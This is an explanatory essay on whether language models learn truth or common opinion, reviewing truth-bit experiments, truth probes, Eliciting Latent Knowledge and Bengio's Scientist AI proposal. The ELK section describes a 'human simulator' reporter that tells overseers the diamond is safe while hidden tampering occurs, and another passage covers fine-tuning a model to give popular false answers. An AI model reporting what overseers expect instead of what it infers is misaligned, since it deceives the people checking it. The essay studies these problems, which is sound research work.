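To study this, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced text to sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. A hidden bit determines whether a sequence is true, which it is with probability ρ. In a true sequence both attributes are correct, and in a false one both are drawn at random from all K attributes. The model is trained on the tokens without being given the bit.

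Suppose the model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the last token. If it has worked out the bit, it can be certain of the correct attribute in a true sequence and spread its probability evenly in a false one. If it ignores the bit, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of ρ and spread the rest. When K is large, the losses are:

| | True sequence | False sequence |
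|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the bit | 0 | ln K |
| Model that ignores the bit | −ln ρ | ln K − ln(1 − ρ) |

True sequences make up a share ρ of the data, so ignoring the bit costs on average

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which peaks at 0.69 nats when half of the sequences are true. It falls to 0.056 nats at ρ = 0.99 and to zero at ρ = 1, where the bit never changes and there is nothing to gain from learning it.

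The model can infer whether a sequence is true by comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorised for that subject. This fails only when a random attribute happens to be correct, which occurs in one in K false sequences on average. The comparison would be useless if the two halves of a sequence were true or false independently of each other.

In this setting, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The errors are spread over many attributes, so with 512 attributes, the correct one appears about six times as often as any particular wrong one even when only 1% of sequences are true.

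### How a single layer can detect a mismatch

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and a normalisation step rescales the result to a standard length. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer that averages evenly over the tokens so far.

In the trained model, each subject adds its correct attribute to the average and subtracts itself, and each attribute likewise adds its correct subject and subtracts itself. "Capital of France" contributes "Paris" minus "capital of France", and "Paris" contributes the opposite, so the two cancel. If the text pairs France with Rome instead, nothing cancels and four separate terms remain. If each term has a strength of 1, the sum has a length of 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false one.

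Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. It divides the vector by its length, so a larger length shrinks everything else in the vector more, including the evidence for the next answer. The model is therefore more confident in its memorised answer after a true pair than after a false one, which lowers the loss.

Normalisation also allows a linear classifier to separate true pairs from false ones. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear classifier can separate them at the first attribute. For example, the pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false. Without normalisation, a pair's total is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so the two true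 pairs have the same combined total as the two false ones. The true pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the false pairs are both below it.

### Facts first, then the truth bit

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the sequences true. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the memorised answer nearly all the probability even after a false pair. A linear classifier could separate true from false contexts only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answers after false pairs.

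The delay makes sense, since the model can't detect a mismatch before it has memorised the facts, and the gain is only 0.056 nats per sequence. Separation took longer when a larger share of the text was true. It still appeared when 99.9% of the text was true, but not at 100%. In the simplified model with fixed attention, it appeared even at 100%, as a by-product of how the model stored facts. A model that could adjust its attention learned to ignore the first pair instead.

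The same sequence occurred in small transformers of two to nine layers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. The researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separation learned on one topic carries over to another.

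Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for these effects in models trained on ordinary text. They had Llama-3-8B complete a sentence about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about four and a half times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. They then shifted the model's internal state in the direction that leads from the average vector for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences, which is evidence that the model uses the difference between the two averages when it predicts text.

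For Pythia-6.9B, they followed the signal through training:

| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false context | AUC for classifying the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Pythia is a base model, so this is direct evidence that matching the distribution of web text can produce this kind of separation. But the two phases overlap, with memorisation and separation rising together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts kept appearing in Pythia's training data. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer mechanism therefore shows how a model could separate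 true from false, but large models probably do it in some other way.

### Events that did not happen

The argument also requires false statements to cluster in real text. For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels 112,276 events by whether they happened. They kept only the events in its training portion labeled "certain", and treated those that certainly did not happen as false assertions. These made up 2.09% of the events. If they were spread at random, two events from the same document would both count as false 0.044% of the time, but they did so 0.09% of the time.

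This measures negated events rather than false claims. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge only from the text. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the label "certain not to have happened", although the sentence may be true. Conversely, an article that confidently described an invented battle would get the same labels as an accurate account of a real one.

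The labelling rules also remove many of the statements most likely to be false. When a document only reports someone's claim about an event, such as a militant group's denial of an attack, annotators should label the event "possible". Ravfogel and colleagues discarded all such events. Their figures therefore show that reports of things not happening tend to appear together, as you would expect in articles about failed rescues, for example, but not whether false claims tend to appear together.

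False claims probably still cluster, because writers differ in reliability and a document usually has one writer or a few. Suppose half of all writers are wrong 10% of the time and the rest are wrong 40% of the time, with independent errors. Two statements by different, randomly chosen writers are both false 6.25% of the time. For two statements by the same writer, the figure is the average of 1% and 16%, or 8.5%. Any variation in accuracy between documents has this effect, but nobody has measured how strong it is on the web.

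### When the falsehoods follow a rule

Truth is easy to recognise when false attributes are random. But many real falsehoods are consistent, because people repeat the same misconception or derive many claims from the same mistaken theory. Ravfogel and colleagues note that real false claims do not vary uniformly like those in their study, but they did not test consistent falsehoods.

Their calculation extends to this case. Suppose each subject has one fixed false attribute, so false sequences always give Lyon as the capital of France. A model that has inferred the bit now predicts the last token perfectly in both kinds of sequence. A model that ignores it has a last-token loss of −ln ρ in true sequences and −ln(1 − ρ) in false ones. The average difference is again H₂(ρ), so the model gains just as much from separating the two kinds of text.

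Consistent falsehoods don't prevent a model from sorting text into two groups, but they can leave it without information about which group is true. For example, if half of the sequences are true, exchanging "true" and "false" changes nothing in the data, as with the reversed world.

### Sources that share a persona

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained models on similar data. They hypothesised that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that models learn to recognise this shared "persona". A model could then connect a reliable medical source with a reliable historical one even though they cover different subjects.

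The researchers tested the idea on arithmetic. Each equation includes a label for its source, an unfamiliar operator, two numbers and a result. They gave every operator two possible meanings and randomly designated one as true. For example, an operator might mean either addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give either 5 or 1. The false answers therefore follow a rule just as consistently as the true ones do.

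In one version of Joshi and colleagues' experiment, two of the four sources used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each source was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of sources was reliable in general. The researchers trained a linear classifier on half of the operators to predict from the models' internal states whether an answer would be truthful, then tested it on the other half. The classifier did better when there was a truthful group, and its results varied widely when there wasn't.

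A further experiment tested what models predict a source will answer on an operator that source has never used. When the training data contained sources that were truthful about every operator, models predicted that a source that had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth. Without such sources, they predicted that even the most truthful source would give the false answer, because the source it most resembled in the training data was wrong about that operator.

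These results show that models can group sources by reliability and apply the grouping to new questions, but not that they can tell which group is reliable, since the experiment with four sources has the same symmetry. The researchers supplied the "truthful" label when they trained the classifier.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the models computed both the true and the false answer. A classifier reading the model's state just before it answered identified the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy, and another identified the false one with 79% to 96%. This held for both truthful and untruthful sources. Comparison classifiers that looked for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 45% to 48% and 24% to 25%. The models apparently computed the answer each group would give and then selected one according to the source.

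Real text seldom labels its sources this clearly, so a model has to infer them from style and content. Joshi and colleagues also made both meanings equally easy to compute, and left open whether true answers are simpler in real text. If they are, a model might favour them even when false answers are just as common.

### Random errors against consistent ones

Krestnikov tested for such a preference by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, while in another each type of problem had one false rule that produced all its errors.

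The usual test of whether a model prefers correct solutions is whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability than a particular wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this test is misleading when errors are random. The wrong solution could take 12 forms on average, and a model that can't predict which one will appear has to divide the probability among them. If it merely matches the text, it gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together get the same total probability.

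His alternative is to divide the probability of the correct solution by the total for that solution and every possible wrong one. A model that only matches the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The results below compare the two measures, and for the consistent rule include only solutions of equal length, because shorter strings tend to be more probable:

| Parameters | Random errors, against the one error in the text | Random errors, against all possible errors | Consistent false rule |
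|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, only the largest model favoured correct solutions. Small models also assign probability to strings that never occur in the text, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no false rule in the corpus, the smallest model assigned the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, while the largest assigned it 99.7%. With a consistent false rule, no model of any size showed a preference for the truth.

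The 59% score mentioned earlier under inductive bias is nine points higher than a model that matched the text perfectly would score. This small departure from the training objective happens to favour the truth.

Krestnikov first suspected that models prefer rules that take less information to store, but his experiments did not support this. In one, he used false rules that required between 1 and 64 stored constants. If he had been right, the largest model should have favored correct solutions more often as the false rules required more constants. Instead, the rate fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

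The simplest false rule in the same experiment was an exception to the general pattern. It was also perfectly consistent, yet models of every size gave the correct solution more than half of the probability. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

He also trained models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, this time keeping the set of possible errors fixed and varying how errors were picked from it for the corpus. When the errors followed a pattern the models could learn, the share for the correct solution fell from 55% to 43%, though the correct solution remained more probable than the particular error that fit the pattern. In these experiments, whatever advantage truth had came largely from the errors being unpredictable.

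All of this concerns mathematics, where one rule is correct for many problems. There is less reason to expect even this small advantage for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

### Reading truth from a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for truth in the internal states of existing models, using a tool called a probe. A probe is usually a simple classifier that takes a model's vector for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true.

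In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a small neural network as the probe, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that a much simpler method also worked. Marks and Tegmark recorded the model's vector at the last token of each statement in a set with known truth values, then averaged the vectors for the true statements and the false statements separately. Their probe classifies a new statement by how far its vector lies along the direction from one average to the other.

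In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that does not need labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to 1, while ruling out a probe that gives 50% to everything. The hope is that truth is one of the few properties that behave this way.

This condition can't determine which end of the direction represents truth. If p(s) + p(not s) = 1, then replacing every probability p with 1 − p gives another probe that satisfies the same condition. Any complete and consistent set of opinions also satisfies it, such as the views of someone who believed everything in the old map, including its errors.

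Probes trained on labelled statements avoid the problem of direction, but they may still detect common opinion instead of truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true and widely said, while "Rome is the capital of France" is false and rarely said. If all the training statements are like these, a probe that detects truth and one that detects common opinion will make the same predictions on them. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the notion of truth that earlier probes found is consistency with most of the examples in the training data.

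### Typos, word order and translation

Two recent studies tested how robust this kind of signal is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it survives changes to a statement's wording, using ten models from four families and four sets of statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words in the style of the film character Yoda, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish.

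They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. For OLMo models, whose training text is public, they confirmed that high perplexity goes with wording that is rare in that text. They then tested three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether the statement was true.

On simple true-or-false statements in their original form, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell as the statements became less familiar, and it fell more for direct questioning than for the probes. The same happened with the other datasets and models. Performance held up no better on statements that a model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Among the Llama models, the neural-network probe lost accuracy fastest on the largest, with 70 billion parameters, while direct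 questioning was slightly more robust in larger models.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way, so the decline was not simply due to probes being trained without typos. It suggests that the information itself had become harder to extract from the model's states.

Some results complicate the explanation that unfamiliarity is to blame. Translation hurt the neural-network probe more than other changes did, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. Topics that were already more familiar weren't always more robust. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Haller and colleagues report slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 in two analyses of the same model and probe on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

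A system that tracked truth could also fail this test, because a typo in a city's name can make it hard for anyone to tell what a statement says, and a machine translation can change its meaning. So the results are good evidence that the signal depends on wording, which makes probes unreliable as lie detectors. They are weaker evidence that the signal represents common opinion instead of truth, since a signal for either would depend on recognising what the statement says.

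### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticised three assumptions behind most probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, which leaves no place for statements the model has learned nothing about. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. The third is that the whole signal is at the final token.

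They assembled about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and had the label "neither". They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair to older probes, they added conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither of them, they counted the answer as "neither".

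Even with this addition, the older probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. They also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe examines every token, learns which ones carry the signal, and trains separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred to new subjects better than the other probes. They also pushed models along each probe's direction and measured how much more this affected the correct continuation than a random one of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their truth direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. An older probe with two directions reached 0.41 despite transferring poorly, so a direction can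 influence a model's answers without reliably indicating truth.

They conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. As evidence, they report a score of 1.93 for their probe on a measure that is 1 if the two directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are at right angles. Part of this result probably comes from having three classes. The direction for truth has to point away from the "neither" statements as well as the false ones, so it can't be exactly opposite to the direction for falsehood. If the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, the angle between the directions would be 120 degrees, and a common definition of the measure would also give 1.93.

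The "neither" signal could also be a reaction to strange names. A model may detect that "Staakess" is an unusual string of letters without representing that it has no information about such a city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented examples need further validation, and suggest using events from after a model's training ended.

### Where truth and common opinion disagree

Truth and common opinion differ little in these three subjects. Most writing about where cities are, or which medicines treat which diseases, is probably correct. Common opinion about synonyms can hardly be wrong, because a word means what people use it to mean. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also define a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports the statement strongly enough. By that definition, a good probe should classify an error as true if every source repeats it.

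Popular misconceptions make a better test, and TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite them. With Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues' neural-network probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 on all of their original datasets, including TruthfulQA, so the model's states contained something that separated true answers from popular false ones. But the probe learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that features such as negation and hedging predict many of those labels. The result therefore doesn't establish that the states contain a signal for truth, though it is compatible with one.

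Joshi and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether they could predict if Alpaca, a model with further training on instructions, would answer truthfully, using its internal state after it had read only the question. A linear probe predicted this moderately well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. The state can't contain information about an answer the model has not yet written. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

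They then trained Alpaca further on either truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on 164 other questions:

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training and test questions had no facts in common, so Alpaca could not have learned the new answers from the training examples. It also improved on whole categories that Joshi and colleagues left out of training, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. It seems the model could already produce many of the correct answers, and the extra training made it more likely to give them.

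Yet the improvement on the separate set was only about 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from habits that suit that benchmark, such as answering "no". The drop after untruthful training was much larger and also appeared on the separate set. The clearest result is that a model can learn to give the popular false answer across many topics, which requires something in its internal states to distinguish that answer from others.

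The probes may be detecting something other than truth. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. A model that had learned to tell expert opinion from popular opinion would produce all of these results. That ability is more useful than repeating whatever is most common, and it tracks truth wherever experts do. But if the experts had all copied the old map, the model would classify the map's errors as true, and none of these probes would reveal the mistake.

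## Can a model be made to report what it infers and not what people write?

A model that has inferred a fact may still output the opposite, because next-token training rewards it for predicting what the writer will say. Suppose that every sentence about the towns now begins with the name of its source. A gazetteer is right about 90% of towns, a newspaper about 80% and a hoax site about only 20%, and their errors are independent. As before, 80% of towns lie on a river. A model has learned all these figures, and its input so far shows that the gazetteer and the newspaper both put Town 417 on a river. The odds that the town really lies on one are

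4 × 9 × 4 = 144 to 1,

or 99.3%, where the 4 comes from the share of river towns, the 9 from the gazetteer and the second 4 from the newspaper.

The next words are "Hoax site: Town 417". The best prediction averages over both possibilities for the town:

P(hoax site writes "river") = 0.993 × 0.2 + 0.007 × 0.8 ≈ 0.204.

The model therefore gives about 80% to "does not lie on a river", a claim that is almost certainly false by its own calculation. If it gave "river" 99.3% instead, its expected loss on the verdict would rise from 0.51 to 3.96 nats. The same holds for text in general. If h stands for the hidden causes of a passage, such as the facts and the writer's reliability and motives, the optimal prediction is

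P(next words | context) = Σ P(h | context) P(next words | h, context).

The truth is one of the things the model averages over, but what comes out is the writer's likely words.

Naming a better source helps only partly. After the name of an encyclopaedia that is as accurate as the gazetteer, the model gives "river" a probability of 89%. No name in this corpus would raise that to the 99.3% the model infers, because no source is that accurate. Someone who knew a source's accuracy a could calculate the model's inference from its output q as (q − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1), which returns 0.993 for the hoax site. But nobody has a table of accuracies for sources on the web. A prompt could also name an imaginary source that is never wrong, but the corpus contains nothing from such a source, so the training text doesn't determine what should follow its name.

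### The translator and the simulator

The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It imagines a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Software then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict the footage correctly then, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

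An obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

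- The direct translator takes what the predictor has calculated about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

People are right about the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. If the plan involves hidden tampering, the translator reports it, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Adding more cases that people judge correctly can't separate the two, so the inductive bias of the learning rule determines which one training produces.

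Mistakes in the labels give a simulator a further advantage over a translator. Suppose people answer 1% of the training questions wrongly, in ways that a good model of people could predict. A translator can at best allow for a 1% chance that each label is wrong, which adds an average of 0.056 nats per question to its loss. A simulator that predicts the mistakes avoids this loss, so training would favour it.

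Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so the simulator is a problem for them as long as nothing rules it out. They don't claim that training will find it, and a method that fails this demanding standard might still work on real networks. But simple repairs have run into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage, so its answers vary a great deal but don't track what happened to the diamond.

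The SmartVault's predictor forecasts video, but a language model raises the same difficulty. Its ordinary output is already a prediction of what a person would write. A probe trained on human labels is a reporter that may have learned to report either what the model infers or what a person would say.

### Two forms for the same sentence

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose changing both the training data and the target. Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he said he thinks current models do represent truth internally, because it helps them predict, but that people have no language in which to ask the models for it.

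His proposed system, Scientist AI, would get this language from the way its developers rewrite the text. In an early version, which Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called a "truthification pipeline", a sentence X that might be false becomes "someone wrote X", which is true. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls the step contextualization, and allows two kinds of record:

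- A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the place and date.
- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.

For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", instead of containing that sentence on its own. Hypotheses whose truth the model has to infer would also take the plain factual form. In the town corpus, every sentence would become a communication act, and "Town 417 lies on a river" would appear only as a hypothesis.

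The system's predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability that y is true given x. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior over causal models updated on all the records. The causal models are programs that describe how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance, and the prior favours shorter programs.

A predictor that reached this target on the town corpus, with the sources' accuracies settled, would answer each kind of query differently:

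| Query, after the gazetteer and the newspaper have both written "river" | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The hoax site writes that Town 417 lies on a river" | 20% |
| "The encyclopaedia writes that Town 417 lies on a river" | 89% |
| "Town 417 lies on a river" | 99% |

Bengio says the model would answer a query about what somebody would say just as an ordinary base model does. In principle the rewriting loses nothing, since one could rebuild next-token probabilities from queries about what a source writes. The question in the third row is new, because next-token training on the original corpus provides no way to ask it.

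But if nobody has measured whether the towns lie on rivers, how does the predictor learn to answer it? A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. Whenever a record says that a source claimed x, the Explainer has to include x itself. Let t be the predictor's probability that a town lies on a river, and a the gazetteer's accuracy. The probability of finding "river" in the gazetteer is then

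P = at + (1 − a)(1 − t).

With a = 0.9 and t = 0.8, P is 0.74. If the gazetteer's entry is "river", the loss −ln P has a slope of −(2a − 1)/P, or −1.08, with respect to t, so training raises t. Training on a record of a claim therefore also trains the model's answer to a factual question.

### The accuracy argument

The argument that such a predictor would be accurate has four steps:

1. Every record is true, even if the claim inside it is false, so the posterior is a well-defined target.
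2. The compulsory hidden statements train the factual form in every domain. Facts should also dominate the explanations, because one fact can explain many claims. If a chemical compound has some property, that explains what many people in different places have written about it, while a causal model without the fact has to account for each claim separately.
3. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior.
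4. Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support then become vanishingly rare.

The last step follows from the third. With the earlier thresholds of 95% for the predictor and 90% for the posterior, almost no answers are overconfident once the predictor is within five percentage points of the posterior on nearly all queries.

The argument depends much more on the third step, which Bengio and colleagues assume. They assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people will ask, and separately that it interprets the statements as people intend. Their conclusion that the predictor would be accurate depends on both assumptions. They acknowledge this and call the assumptions about facts and language "empirical adequacy premises", which would have to be confirmed in a working system. The paper also bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, under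 further assumptions about the training process.

Convergence would also allow some guarantees about uncertain matters. The data settle the posterior probability of rain on a given day in 2030, even though they do not settle whether it will rain. So the statement "the posterior probability is between 0.90 and 0.96" is already either true or false. If the predictor's error is at most 0.02, an answer of 0.93 shows that the statement is true.

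Bengio said in 2025 that the hope is for a system that may withhold what it has worked out but won't lie when it is confident. This guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The 2026 version of the guarantee allows exceptions on rare queries and measures accuracy by distance from the posterior, which can itself be wrong.

### Objections that Bengio and colleagues consider

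Bengio and colleagues argue that the data can include moral statements without settling whether moral claims can be true, because "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. They add that their guarantees cover only claims that have a definite truth value, and that nothing ensures convergence to moral truth. But training still requires somebody to decide which sentences make claims with a definite truth value, because the Explainer has to include the truth of each claim among its hypotheses.

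In practice, exact Bayesian inference takes far too much computation, and the data are finite. The paper responds that its guarantees are asymptotic, and that in the meantime users should leave a safety margin and have the system abstain when it is unsure. But the margin depends on how far the predictor is from the posterior, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work.

Predictions can also change what they predict. When voters trust a system's election forecasts, for instance, more than one possible forecast might come true if released. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor treat the release of a forecast as an outside intervention and estimate its effects. Separate software would then choose what to release, using rules that people can inspect.

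Bengio and colleagues also discuss Christiano and colleagues' problem. In the SmartVault, the predictor's internal variables have no names, so nobody knows which ones represent the diamond. Scientist AI's hidden statements are ordinary sentences, so anyone can ask about them. The Explainer must also give its reasons in such sentences, and the predictor assigns each a probability that is used to compute the final answer. An appealing explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, since a network could contain information that never appears in any sentence.

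That concession may be too narrow. Even if people can understand a sentence, the network's probability for it could still follow what they would conclude, as the human simulator's plain-English answers do.

### What has been built

So far the proposal is mostly a specification. Bengio and colleagues define the rewriting step only by what it must achieve and provide no completed algorithm. They likewise describe the training objective by where its minimum must lie. The paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the assumptions "would benefit from empirical stress-testing".

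Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The other would continue training an existing model with the new data and objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees that require training from scratch. He said early work had found that most open models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, and he suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. This makes it harder to check whether the new training reduces a model's abilities, but it isn't evidence about whether the training makes a model more honest.

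Outside criticism is also scarce. Rob Wiblin may have raised the most useful challenges so far when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours. Bengio had said that current models would start to call the earth flat if the claim appeared often enough in their training data. Wiblin pointed out that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, at least where a model recognises the theory and isn't playing a believer, and said that biases most people share are better evidence for his point.

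Wiblin also asked whether a system that learned about verified facts from mathematics and the hard sciences could apply the idea to psychology. He could imagine it working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. The exact posterior would behave that way if the evidence were thin, but a trained network could fail differently. If it had come to treat the factual form as meaning "what experts agree on", it would be confidently wrong wherever the experts were wrong. In 2025 an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, and Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the hidden statements might drift. He had arguments against it but couldn't rule it out.

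### What ties the factual form to the truth?

Wiblin asked whether one could train the system without any verified claims, and Bengio said no, because verified claims teach the network the factual form. He added that whether a theorem is true hardly matters to a question about human psychology. Theorems and program outputs may therefore show the network how to state a fact, but they provide little evidence about which towns lie on rivers. The predictor has to infer that from claims, a prior and whatever measurements exist.

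Claims alone don't show whether sources tend to state the truth or its opposite, as with the reversed world. The formula gives the same P of 0.74 if the gazetteer is 10% accurate and the town is 20% likely to lie on a river, but finding "river" in the gazetteer then lowers t. Either a prior that favours honest sources or survey results for a few towns would settle which case holds. Sources that write about both checkable and uncheckable things could also help. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that the system would learn which sources are truthful and apply that to new subjects.

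Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose again that every source relies on the same old map and reads it correctly 80% of the time. Five sources say that Town 417 lies on a river. If river and no river were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the map shows a river are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Whether the town is actually on a river depends on the map's accuracy, which the claims give no evidence about. If the prior probability that the map is right is 50%, 90% or 99%, the posterior probability of a river is about the same. The predictor would be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense in each case.

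They do require the data to be informative, meaning that in the limit the records must reveal as much about the correct causal model as all observable statements together would. But a statement counts as observable only if someone might observe it directly or it follows from things someone might observe. If nobody will ever survey the towns, the data can meet this requirement and any conclusion about the map's accuracy will still depend on the prior.

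The compulsory hidden statement doesn't help here either. Once the Explainer has proposed "the map shows a river at Town 417", the claims depend only on the map. The slope of the loss with respect to t is zero, so training on the records of those claims no longer changes the answer to the factual question. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to dominate explanations because beliefs usually have facts among their causes. That is plausible for most subjects, and the map probably came from a survey. But the shortest explanation of these claims includes only the map, because adding the real rivers makes it longer without improving the fit.

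A few direct observations can be enough to estimate the accuracy of a much larger body of claims, provided that the observed claims resemble the rest. Suppose surveyors visit 100 towns and find that the map is right about 90 of them. A predictor that initially gave every accuracy rate equal probability would now give the map about an 89% chance of being right about another town, however many sources had copied it. If the surveyors visited only big cities, where maps tend to be better, the predictor could become overconfident about villages.

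It therefore matters which statements receive the factual form, and the published examples do not entirely fit the rule. The rule admits only measurements, computations and proofs, and Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories should enter as claims so that the system need not accept the current consensus. Yet their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements. If developers add such conclusions by judgement, a network could learn to predict which statements developers would accept, as the human simulator does.

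Mistakes in this part of the data are also serious, because updating on a factual observation gives it a probability of exactly 1, which no contrary evidence can lower. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That may be right for teaching the factual form, but the exact posterior would treat each false record as certain. He also suggested to 80,000 Hours that scientific observations might need their own form, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. Recording "the laboratory reported a reading of 21 degrees" would avoid false certainty, but it would also turn the measurement into another claim and leave even less data that the system takes as given.

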